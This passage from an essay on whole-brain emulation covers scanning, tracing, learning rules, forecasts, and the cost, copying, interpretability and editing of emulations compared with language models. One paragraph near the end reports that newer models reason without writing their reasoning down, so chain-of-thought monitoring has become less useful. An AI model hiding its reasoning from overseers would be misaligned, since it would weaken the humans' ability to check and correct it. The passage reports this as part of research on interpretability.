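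The largest human sample is about the size of the mouse sample. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) imaged 1.05 cubic millimetres of cortex that surgeons had removed from an epilepsy patient. A 1.2-litre brain holds 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is about 0.00009 per cent of a brain, or slightly less than a millionth. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives the share as 0.00007 per cent in one place and 0.000001 per cent in another, and the second figure is too low by a factor of almost 90. The checked portion was smaller still, because people had checked only 104 of the map's roughly 16,000 cells when it was released.

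### The scanning arithmetic

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. Allowing for downtime, such a machine records at best about 200 million voxels a second. At a voxel size of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, so one microscope covers about 6.3 cubic millimetres a year. A mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years, or four years with 20 machines. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

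Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) showed that expansion microscopy can also produce a dense map. They expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. At that pace, one microscope would cover 1.35 cubic millimetres a year and take about 900,000 years to image a human brain.

The microscope Tavakoli's team used was not built for speed and recorded about 17 million voxels a second. A system called ExA-SPIM records 946 million and has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in a day, but its images were not sharp enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with the sharpness Tavakoli's team achieved, the scan would go about 56 times faster.

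| Method | Volume per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 6.3 mm³ | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, as Tavakoli's team ran it | 1.35 mm³ | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, at ExA-SPIM's speed | 75 mm³ | 7 | 16,000 |

The bottom row describes a machine that does not exist yet. The top row is also optimistic, because it assumes that microscopes sustain their best effective rate for years. The Allen Institute's project allots two of these microscopes and five years to 10 cubic millimetres, or one microscope-year per cubic millimetre, including time to develop the method. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates elsewhere that scanning a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 machines, or 200 to 250 microscope-years rather than 80.

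The price of a scan depends heavily on the method. Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes over five years would take about 38,000 machines at $0.5 million to $10 million each, or $19 billion to $380 billion in total, plus about as much again for maintenance. ExA-SPIM systems cost $175,000 to $250,000 each. A one-year scan would need 16,000 of them, for $2.8 billion to $4 billion, and a five-year scan would need a fifth as many. This excludes staff, chemicals and buildings, and each extra round of staining adds imaging time.

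The images would also take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per voxel, a mouse brain produces about an exabyte (a million terabytes) and a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). The human sample supports this estimate. It filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain, about 1.1 million times as large, would fill 1.6 zettabytes. Li and colleagues (2024) compressed electron-microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing. At that rate, the images of a human brain would take up about 20 exabytes. Schons estimates that the finished map of neurons and connections would take up only 1 to 10 petabytes, so a project could in principle discard nearly all the data after tracing. That would be risky while scientists disagree about which details matter.

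### Tracing the neurons

Software must assign each voxel to a neuron. It makes two kinds of mistake, splitting one neuron into pieces or joining two that only touch. Even at a low error rate, mistakes accumulate along long fibres. With images 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 of them. If the software makes an average of one mistake per 100,000 images, it will trace about 60 per cent of such axons correctly. An axon ten centimetres long passes through five million images, and its tracing will contain about 50 mistakes.

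People then have to find and correct the mistakes, which has been the most expensive part of mapping a brain. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. For a large neuron in the mouse cortex, proofreaders need about 40 hours just for the nearby branches of its axon. By January 2025 they had corrected about 1,700 axons in the MICrONS volume, belonging to 1.4 per cent of its neurons. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each cell. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full time for a year. Whole neurons would take longer, because the sample was a slab 0.17 millimetres thick and many of the axons were cut short.

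Even so, costs have fallen steeply. Mapping the worm in the 1980s cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or $5 million for the whole animal. The fly cost about $214 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish about $100. These are small neurons in small brains, though, and Schons reports that a rodent neuron often still costs about $1,000. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues set budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse map and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron.

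Most of the remaining saving would have to come from automation. In 2025 Januszewski and colleagues presented PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes ways to join the fragments and then checks whether the resulting neuron has a plausible shape. It raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Schons expects that with almost no human proofreading, a first mouse map could cost $200 million to $300 million and later ones $50 million to $75 million each. For a human brain, an 84-fold gain would still leave 3.6 billion of the 300 billion hours of proofreading. The work would have to be almost entirely automated, which no longer seems far-fetched given how AI has improved.

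Barcoding might avoid much of the tracing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own random combination of up to 18 marker proteins. If a fibre disappears at a damaged slice, software can use the neuron's combination to find it on the other side. In a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the viruses have to enter the neurons while the animal is alive, and a promising type that spreads through the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. A person who wanted to be copied this way would first need gene therapy throughout the brain.

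### What the images leave out

As research on the worm showed, a wiring map does not reveal how strongly one neuron affects another. Electron microscopes show shapes but very little chemistry, so they can't tell apart most receptors (the proteins that respond to a neurotransmitter) or ion channels. For a small animal, modellers can hope to fill the gap by recording every neuron while the animal is alive. In a mouse, light scatters too much for a microscope to pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, 1.4 per cent of the mouse's brain, at two frames a second, which is far too slow to catch individual spikes. In people, surgeons have to insert electrodes, which pick up about a thousand neurons at most. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron will probably never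 be possible.

Modellers of a human brain would therefore have to infer what each neuron does from what it looks like. Expansion microscopy helps because the gel leaves room for antibodies that attach to chosen proteins and glow. Tavakoli's team used them to distinguish synapses that excite from those that inhibit, and to mark gap junctions, which electron microscopes often miss. Other groups have labelled more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. Researchers don't know which proteins, or how many, an emulation would need.

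Schons compares inferring a brain's activity from its structure with speech recognition. Whisper, a transcription program, learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text. Similarly, a program might learn to predict activity from structure if researchers gave it many pieces of brain that they had first recorded and then mapped. There is some evidence that this could work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger ones were stronger. But this result covers only one property of one kind of connection, far less than a model of a whole brain would need. MICrONS produced the first paired dataset from a mammal on the scale of a cubic millimetre. Schons measures the data needed in cubic millimetres of tissue multiplied by hours of recording, and he can't say whether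 a working prototype would take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of these units. He would spend $50 million to $100 million to find out, and he accepts that the idea might fail entirely.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two famous projects tried to model large pieces of brain without waiting for a map of the connections. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with rat cortex. Its team placed cell bodies of 60 types at the densities anatomists had measured, gave each cell branches copied from real neurons, and fitted its ion channels to recordings from brain slices. The software then put connections where branches came close together and removed the surplus until the number of synapses was plausible.

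The model that the project published in 2024 has 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the roughly 200 million neurons in a rat's brain. Its spontaneous activity resembled that of a living rat, and it responded to a simulated whisker movement with timing accurate to within milliseconds. When the team silenced chosen cells, the effects matched those in animal experiments.

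Its wiring, however, was a guess, and the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected in 2021 that such a brain is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". The team also borrowed measurements from mice, older rats and neighbouring areas of cortex. As with the worm, a match with recordings does not prove that the settings are right. Billeh and colleagues (2020) tuned an Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons, until the neurons fired much as real ones do. Three years later, Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with a different measurement, the pattern of currents flowing across the layers of the cortex. It did not match until they changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

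The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Schons judges that the work that began with Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. The Human Brain Project left behind EBRAINS, a platform where neuroscientists share data and software. It did not deliver a working copy of a human brain, and could hardly have done so, since less than a millionth of one has been mapped even today.

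Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Jianfeng Feng's group simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The group based the model on scans of Feng's own brain, but those scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. The software chose the connections between neurons at random, within the limits set by the scans. The simulated blood-oxygen signal correlated with Feng's real one at 0.75 across the cortex, partly because the group had tuned the model to match it.

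Models whose wiring is generated from statistics can be good tools for studying cortex in general. But if the brain stores experience largely in which neurons connect and how strongly, random wiring doesn't preserve it, and Feng's model has none of his memories even though it has the rough proportions of his brain.

### The rules by which a brain changes

A team with a perfect map of a brain and knowledge of how every neuron responds to its input could build a frozen emulation, in which neurons and their connections don't change with experience. It might behave sensibly for seconds or perhaps minutes. To carry on a conversation and remember it the next day, the emulation would also need update rules that describe how neurons and connections change, and these rules work over very different timescales.

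| Timescale | What changes | How well models cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages and spikes | Well. Detailed equations date from 1952 |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses tire or become briefly more effective | Fairly well. Simple models fit laboratory data |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses become lastingly stronger or weaker | Partly. Rules fit some experiments and fail on others |
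| Days to weeks | Synapses and branches grow and disappear | Poorly. There are few measurements to fit |

A common rule for the minutes-to-hours range compares the timing of two spikes. Let Δt be the time at which the receiving neuron fires minus the time at which the sending neuron fires. The strength w of the synapse between them then changes by

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Δw = −B e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

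where A and B set the size of the change and τ is some tens of milliseconds. If the sender fires just before the receiver, and so may have helped to cause the spike, the synapse grows stronger. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. The rule is elegant, but it fails to predict what happens when neurons fire quickly or in bursts. Better versions consider several spikes at once or track the calcium that enters the synapse. Even these leave out much of the chemistry behind lasting memories, in which cells switch genes on and build new proteins.

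The rules are hard to improve because the sharpest microscopes need dead tissue, so a researcher can use them to image a synapse before or after a lesson, but not both. Comparing two animals does not solve this, since no synapse in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Microscopes that work on living brains can image the same place day after day, but they can't show a synapse's fine structure and molecules in the detail that a rule would have to predict.

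One way round this is to use many similar cells. A laboratory could grow human neurons of a known type in small wells, stimulate them in a set way, wait for a fixed time, then kill and examine them. Each well gives one point on a curve, and many wells together show how that type of neuron changes. At roughly $30 to $100 per well for cells, chemicals and microscope time, a million measurements would cost up to $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion including equipment, more than the cheapest version of the brain scan. If each measurement occupies a microscope for half an hour, the smaller programme needs about 60 microscopes and the larger one about 6,000.

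The number of measurements needed to model how neurons learn depends on how many factors affect their learning. Testing a thousand types of neuron in ten chemical conditions, with ten patterns of input and at ten points in time, would take a million measurements. If the result also depends on which of a hundred kinds of partner the neuron is connected to, the total rises to a hundred million. Neurons in a dish might also learn differently from neurons in a head, in which case even a hundred million measurements would give the wrong learning rules.

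Small errors in the update rules could matter a good deal. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories, as does lack of sleep, though neither changes the wiring very much at first. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might start out as a recognisable person and then drift, as a person might if permanently drugged. Most of the update rules are probably common to all people, so once researchers had worked them out, they could reuse them with some adjustment for genetic differences. Each new emulation would then mainly require a scan of the person's brain.

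### Might less detail be enough?

An emulation may be able to leave out much of this. The fly model made good predictions even though it treated all neurons as identical and fitted only one number. Modellers think that two to five compartments per neuron capture what matters about its shape for many purposes, although the most elaborate models use thousands. Some of the missing chemistry may also be visible in the wiring images. Tavakoli's team trained software that accurately predicted where certain synaptic proteins lie from the structural image alone. And people can lose a fair amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, so thought can't depend on getting every synapse right.

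I find the argument from injury the weakest of these,

 because a damaged brain goes on learning and can shift work to the parts that remain. An emulation with missing or mistaken update rules could not recover in that way. Damage is also different from a systematic error. A stroke destroys some synapses and leaves the rest alone, whereas a wrong assumption about a receptor would affect every synapse that has it, much as the wrong assumption about glutamate did throughout the fly model.

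The level of detail needed also depends on the use. A company testing epilepsy drugs might need only a model of a typical mouse cortex that runs for a minute and forms no memories. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation would need a lasting model of their own brain, including its memories.

Only testing can settle the matter, and researchers would naturally start with a mouse. They could repeat the tests suggested for the fly, on a trained animal's memories and on the effects of silencing neurons, and also see whether the emulation learns a new maze. They would have far less to check a human emulation against. It could answer questions about its childhood, and its family could say whether it seemed like the same person, but researchers would have no recording of the original's neurons for comparison. The scan would also have destroyed the brain, so if the technicians had failed to label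 a protein that turned out to matter, they could not go back and label it.

### When it might happen

The published dates are hard to compare, because they refer to different achievements.

| Forecast | Date | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 4 and 5 | 2019 to 2068 | A million dollars buys enough computing power. No scan is required |
| Schons, optimistic | Mouse in the mid-2030s, human in the late 2040s | A biologically faithful model with a virtual body, whose connections grow and disappear |
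| Schons, conservative | Mouse 10 to 20 years later, human 20 to 50 years later | The same |
| Allen Institute | Fly and zebrafish in three to eight years, human in "a few decades" | A model that behaves as the brain does, and for the same reasons |

Schons's optimistic dates assume generous funding and no serious setbacks. His conservative dates put a human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. His standard is biologically demanding, but it doesn't require the model to preserve a particular person, and he says it is completely unclear how much accuracy preserving a person would take. He budgets about $100 million for an insect, but he is least sure about the growth and pruning of connections and the interactions of neuromodulators, which he marks with question marks instead of full prices.

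The Allen Institute's May 2026 article reports on the survey that Schons led, and the article's main scientific source, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote that survey. Because the two are not independent, their agreement on "a few decades" is weaker evidence than it might seem.

All these forecasts largely extend past trends in cost and technique. Advanced AI could break those trends by taking over the tracing, the design of experiments and much of the modelling, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tissue to be processed. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature before they can be tested. Each block of tissue needs four or five days of soaking, swelling and imaging, and a brain contains over a million blocks. A careful team would also want to copy at least one mouse, and preferably several, before scanning a person, because the scan would be fatal. Some of this work can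 overlap, but the team would need the update rules before it could run a meaningful test on a mouse, and would need to finish that test before moving to a human. Once AI can do the research, the whole sequence might take six months if everything worked the first time and the team had around $10 billion for equipment, but a year or more is more likely. By then the same AI could presumably do most of the work that people had wanted emulations to do.

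## One human emulation compared with a language model

Suppose the scanning and measuring have succeeded, and a company has a working emulation of one person that can learn and remember. The company could give it the same office work that it now gives to a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The language model has a price list, but the emulation's price has to be calculated from its number of neurons and synapses, and depends mostly on computer memory.

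### What an hour would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues costed two models of a human brain, and the more detailed one is a reasonable place to start. It divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses tire and recover with use. The computer advances the model in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so each second of the emulation's life takes 10,000 steps. A neuron then needs about 3.45 million operations per second and a synapse about 80,000:

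86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 3.0 × 10¹⁷

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁹

Simulating the synapses accounts for 98 per cent of the computation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind per second, so the brain emulation would need 209,000 of them. The H100 is far faster at multiplying dense tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular to benefit from that speed.

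This model cannot form lasting memories, and adding update rules roughly doubles the work. However, most of the work is unnecessary, because if a neuron fires about once a second, nothing reaches a given synapse at nearly all of the 10,000 steps. An event-driven program skips the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculates how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, which reduces the work on synapses 800-fold. The neurons still need an update at every step, which limits the overall reduction to about 44-fold, and bookkeeping and communication between chips might lower it to 25-fold. Storing numbers in 16 bits rather than 32 then doubles the speed of each chip.

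| Version of the model | Operations per second | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Without lasting learning | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 |
| With update rules | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 450,000 |
| Synapses updated only when a spike arrives | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 18,000 |
| The same, in 16-bit numbers | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9,000 |

Memory is the harder limit. Each synapse that learns needs about 32 bytes to record its target, strength and recent activity, which makes 5.4 petabytes for the whole brain. Storing these values with fewer bits could reduce the total to perhaps 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a state of 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips. El Capitan, one of the largest supercomputers, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, just about enough to hold one emulation without compression.

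A plausible central estimate is that it would take 20,000 H100s to run one emulation, which would cost $40,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. But 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, or about 9 bytes per synapse. The estimate therefore depends on engineers shrinking the emulation's stored state by half or more, mainly by deleting the weakest synapses. Deleting them might be harmless, since synapses vary greatly in strength, but nobody has tested this on a detailed model of a brain. Without that reduction, the emulation would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour.

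The largest simulation so far suggests that the memory estimate is about right. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The whole brain needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which have 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, even though its synapses never change. In a smaller test, the team cut memory use to 21.8 per cent, partly by not storing the synapses. Because the software had generated the connections at random, it could regenerate them from a stored seed whenever a neuron fired. This method would not work for emulating a particular person, whose connections would have to be copied from their brain.

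How well other kinds of compression work depends on the details. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) reduced the state of each neuron in a fly model from 41 bits to 24. Only 42 per cent of spikes still occurred at exactly the same moments, but the overall pattern of activity barely changed, and the model classified all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits exactly as before. A cruder 24-bit format suppressed 63 per cent of the spikes and changed 987 of the classifications. Classifying digits is a much less demanding test than whether a human emulation remains the same person for a year.

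### What the language model costs

A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models generate. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a language model would write it for 3 to 9 cents. A model that reasons at length before answering might generate ten times as many tokens, and the memo would still cost less than a dollar. A professional who charges $200 an hour and takes three hours would cost $600, and the emulation, working at the same pace, would cost $120,000.

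Developers rarely publish how many chips they use to run a frontier model. If one copy of the model takes 8 to 16 H100s, the emulation's 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. If it takes 100, they could run 200. The AI 2027 forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run about 2,000 emulations if all of them were used.

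Language models are cheap to run partly because their weights stay the same during use, so a chip can read a weight once and apply it to many customers' conversations. Newly copied emulations could share a list of which neuron connects to which, but that list makes up only about a quarter of the data on each synapse. The rest changes from moment to moment and differs between copies.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a more general reason to expect engineered AI to be cheaper to run. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because human thought represents the task slowly and redundantly. A faithful emulation would also need about an hour of simulated time, and its hardware would have to simulate every spike. Sandberg concludes that emulation makes sense if people cannot work out how else to build AI, or if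 they want to copy particular brains for their properties or individuality. People have since found other ways to build AI, so only the second reason remains.

Better hardware will reduce the cost, though perhaps more slowly than the progress of AI chips might suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, but the rate at which chips read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the rate at which they exchange data 1.4-fold. An emulation depends heavily on both of these slower-growing rates.

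### Why it would run at roughly human pace

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* assumes that a typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a person. To run at N times human speed, the chips must finish each step in 100/N microseconds. If 20,000 chips share the brain, each holds 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them at full speed. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons, even before the chips exchange any spikes.

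Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic but not the messages between chips. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop through the network, longer than a whole step at a hundred times human speed. Some of this delay can be hidden, because spikes also take time to travel through a brain. In Feng and colleagues' model, a spike arrives on average 76 steps after it leaves, so the software can send messages while the chips are calculating. Engineers would still need to keep closely linked neurons on the same chip, since the shortest delays last only one step. At a thousand times human speed, the neurons' arithmetic alone would require more than two million H100s.

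Even a fivefold speedup is probably optimistic. If neurons fire once a second, the emulation has to read and rewrite about 64 bytes per synapse every second, or 11 petabytes a second for the whole brain. 20,000 H100s can theoretically move 60 petabytes a second, but scattered reads like these usually reach 10 to 30 per cent of the maximum, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second, so the emulation might run slower than real time. Deleting half the synapses would allow roughly one to three times human speed. Recordings from people often show average firing rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and at 4 spikes a second the traffic would be four times heavier.

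Existing simulations are mostly slower still. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated patches of 32 areas of a monkey's visual cortex, about 15 times slower than real time. They describe communication between computers as the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons. In an emulation on 20,000 chips, each chip would have to handle about 11 times as many synapses as in their simulation, and run 15 times faster to reach real time. Newer chips would provide only part of that improvement, and the rest would have to come from software.

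Small networks on specialised hardware do much better. The table combines Golosio's result with figures that Ye and Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| Network | Neurons | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex | 77,000 | 35 reconfigurable chips | 20 times faster than life |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | From 18 times faster to 5.8 times slower |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | One reconfigurable chip | Slightly faster than life |
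| Monkey visual cortex, in part | 4.1 million | 32 graphics processors | 15 times slower |
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 82,944 supercomputer nodes | 578 times slower |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 times slower |

Intel designed its Loihi 2 chip to imitate nervous tissue, so it keeps memory beside the processors and does little work when no neurons fire. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, found that their simulation of the fruit fly brain ran faster than real time only when the neurons fired sparsely. Intel's largest system of this kind, Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 such machines for the neurons and about 1,300 for the synapses.

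In 1994 Hanson gave the example of an upload running 260 times faster than a person, on a nanomechanical computer rather than present chips, inside a body 7 millimetres tall. He supposed that emulating a brain at ordinary speed needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. The detailed model above starts from 14,000 times as many operations and needs about 28 times as much memory. A thousandfold speed-up therefore requires a much simpler model of the brain, a very different kind of computer, or both.

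A language model also has to work in sequence, because it writes one token at a time. But each token takes one pass through the network, not thousands of tiny steps, and today's models commonly write tens of words a second.

### Simpler neurons and distillation

Sandberg compares two well-known neuron models. The detailed Hodgkin–Huxley equations take about 1,200 operations per millisecond, while Izhikevich's simplified model takes 13 and still reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons. Using the simpler model would cut the arithmetic per step from 11 microseconds to about 0.1, but it would hardly reduce the number of chips, because synapses fill most of the memory. The emulation would therefore become cheaper only if it ran faster, so that each rented hour produced more hours of thought, and it could do so only if engineers also overcame the limit that memory traffic puts on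 speed.

Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, could save far more. AI companies already use it to make cheap versions of their models. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain's abilities. That is 1/14,000 of what the detailed model needs, and about 15 H100s could supply it for $30 an hour. His estimate does not show that anyone could compress an emulation of a particular person that far, because it concerns only the brain's abilities.

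The cost of distillation depends on what the smaller network learns from. If it learns only from what the emulation says, training data will be scarce. A person talking nonstop produces about 9,000 words an hour, which at $40,000 an hour is more than $4 a word. If engineers instead train a replacement for one brain region at a time, they can use every spike that enters or leaves that region. The whole brain produces about 86 billion spikes a second. Engineers might reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour quite cheaply this way, but reproducing how a person's beliefs and attachments develop over years may require running the original emulation for years and recording it.

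A distilled copy that matched only the emulation's conversation would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary. It would be trained on much more information about the person, but it could still invent a memory when asked about something that training hadn't covered.

### Copies and what they keep

Engineers can copy both kinds of mind exactly, but an emulation's file is much larger. A language model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, and a 400-gigabit line could send it to another city in under a minute. A 3.5-petabyte emulation would take about 19 hours over the same line. Copying it within a data centre could take seconds, because thousands of chips could each send a part at the same time. Storing a paused copy at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $70,000 a month, which is less than the cost of running it for two hours.

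A copy of an emulation starts with the original's mind as it was at the moment of copying. If the original spent six years training as a surgeon, the copy is a surgeon. It also remembers the original's wedding, dislikes the same colleagues and feels bound by the same promises. Hanson notes that the two minds then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy keeps the original's loyalties at first but may lose the circumstances that supported them. A copy that wakes in another firm, with no home and a spouse who lives with the original, might feel differently about its employer within a week.

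Language models keep less of what happens to them than emulations would. A conversation does not normally change the weights, so a thousand copies remain the same model, and each retains nothing from its conversation afterward unless the software saves notes. This makes them easy to manage, because a developer can train one improved version and replace all the others. If a firm taught one emulation a new skill and replaced the others with copies of it, the others would lose everything they had learned since they were copied.

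The firm might prefer to merge the copies. Suppose one copy studies tax law for a year while another studies medicine. Both started with the same synapses, so an engineer could try averaging their strengths. Developers do this with artificial networks, and the average of two models trained from the same starting point can keep much of what each learned. Averaging might work for two emulations that separated an hour ago. After a year, each brain would have grown connections that the other lacks, and many of their shared synapses would have changed in opposite directions. Nothing would show the engineer which changes store the tax law. The merged emulation would have two sets of memories of the same year. It might know a little of each subject, or the averaging might upset the balance between excitation and inhibition and cause seizures.

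### What can be read

An engineer could pause an emulation and read the voltage of any neuron or the strength of any synapse. Nobody can do this with a living person, but recording even a few neurons reveals a good deal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a study in which Khanna and colleagues recorded 272 neurons in the frontal cortex of five people. The activity showed the structure of a word, including the order of its sounds, before the person spoke it. With access to all 86 billion neurons in an emulation, researchers should be able to read much more.

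However, complete access to a system does not amount to understanding it. When Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of the Atari processor, they could read every transistor and disable them one at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, from starting, but those transistors were not dedicated to that game. They were parts of general-purpose circuits that the game happened to depend on. The chip at least had designers, who divided it into modules with known jobs. The brain evolved without such a plan, and one person's memories are probably spread across parts that do many other things.

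Researchers face a similar problem with language models, because training, rather than a designer, determines what each part does. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. The researchers used it to show, for example, how the model plans a rhyme before writing the line. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did.

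Some tools now give quick, partial readings of a language model's internal activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one called the Jacobian lens. Researchers build the lens by calculating how small changes in the model's activity at one layer affect later results, then averaging over many positions in many texts. This gives a table for translating the activity into concepts that the model is using but that may not appear in its output. Because some positions contribute mostly noise, the new version sorts the activity into clusters, fits a separate table to each and learns to discard the poor ones. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

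Two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions for interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long hoped to understand models fully by breaking them into meaningful components. The need for interpretability has nevertheless grown. Developers rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

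Language models are probably still easier to study than an emulation would be. A researcher can run a million experiments on a small model for less than an hour of emulation would cost, and can calculate exactly how each weight affects an answer. But human brains share a layout that neurologists have studied for more than a century. Neurologists know, for instance, that a person who loses both hippocampi can hardly form new memories of events. That knowledge would carry over from one emulation to the next, while a finding about one language model may not hold for its successor.

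### What can be changed

Developers change a language model mainly by training it further, either on examples of good answers or to produce answers that score higher. This method is powerful but imprecise. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give models good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

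More targeted methods exist, but they are fragile. Model editing tries to correct a single fact by changing a few chosen weights. Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96 per cent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues tested the methods under more realistic conditions, in which the model had to produce the whole answer unaided, and success fell to 38.5 per cent. When they edited the same model repeatedly, the methods failed badly within a thousand edits.

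The owner of an emulation could first try to change it by teaching it, as people normally change one another. An engineer could also imitate a drug by strengthening or weakening every synapse that has a certain receptor. This would be safer than a real drug in some ways, since the dose would be exact, it could not harm the liver, and the engineer could restore a saved state if something went wrong. The engineer could also imitate a lesion by switching off a group of neurons. But drugs and lesions usually affect many abilities at once, and a company that wanted a more patient accountant would have little idea which neurons to alter.

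It could still proceed by trial and error, making a different change to each of a hundred copies and keeping the best. At $40,000 an hour and human speed, running one copy for a week would cost $6.7 million, and a hundred copies $670 million. A week might also be too short to notice a slow change in judgement or mood. This would be a practical way to redesign people only if emulations became far cheaper or faster.

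Engineers might also train an emulation as they train a language model. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulators that work backwards from an error in a neuron's activity to the settings that caused it. Researchers use them to fit models to recordings, but in principle they could use the same calculation to make an emulation give better answers. At present, this would take far too much computation for a whole brain, because the calculation has to go back through 10,000 steps for every second of thought. Spikes add to the difficulty because they are sudden jumps, and the method works best with smooth changes.

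Hanson expected that people would be unable to change uploads much without understanding how the brain is organised. Language models are evidence against this, because developers have changed them a great deal without understanding them. This was possible because developers had a measurable goal, a method for adjusting every weight towards it, and trials cheap enough to repeat many times. An emulation might eventually offer all three. The main difference from today's language models is the cost of each trial, and a distilled emulation that ran for $30 an hour would remove most of it.

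The remaining difference is what the owner wants. A language model's owner doesn't mind if retraining leaves little of last year's model, provided the new one works better. An emulation is worth its extra cost only to someone who needs a particular person, and each round of training would make it less like that person. Its owner would therefore have a reason not to change it, even after learning how.

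## The proposal to build emulations as a safer route to advanced AI

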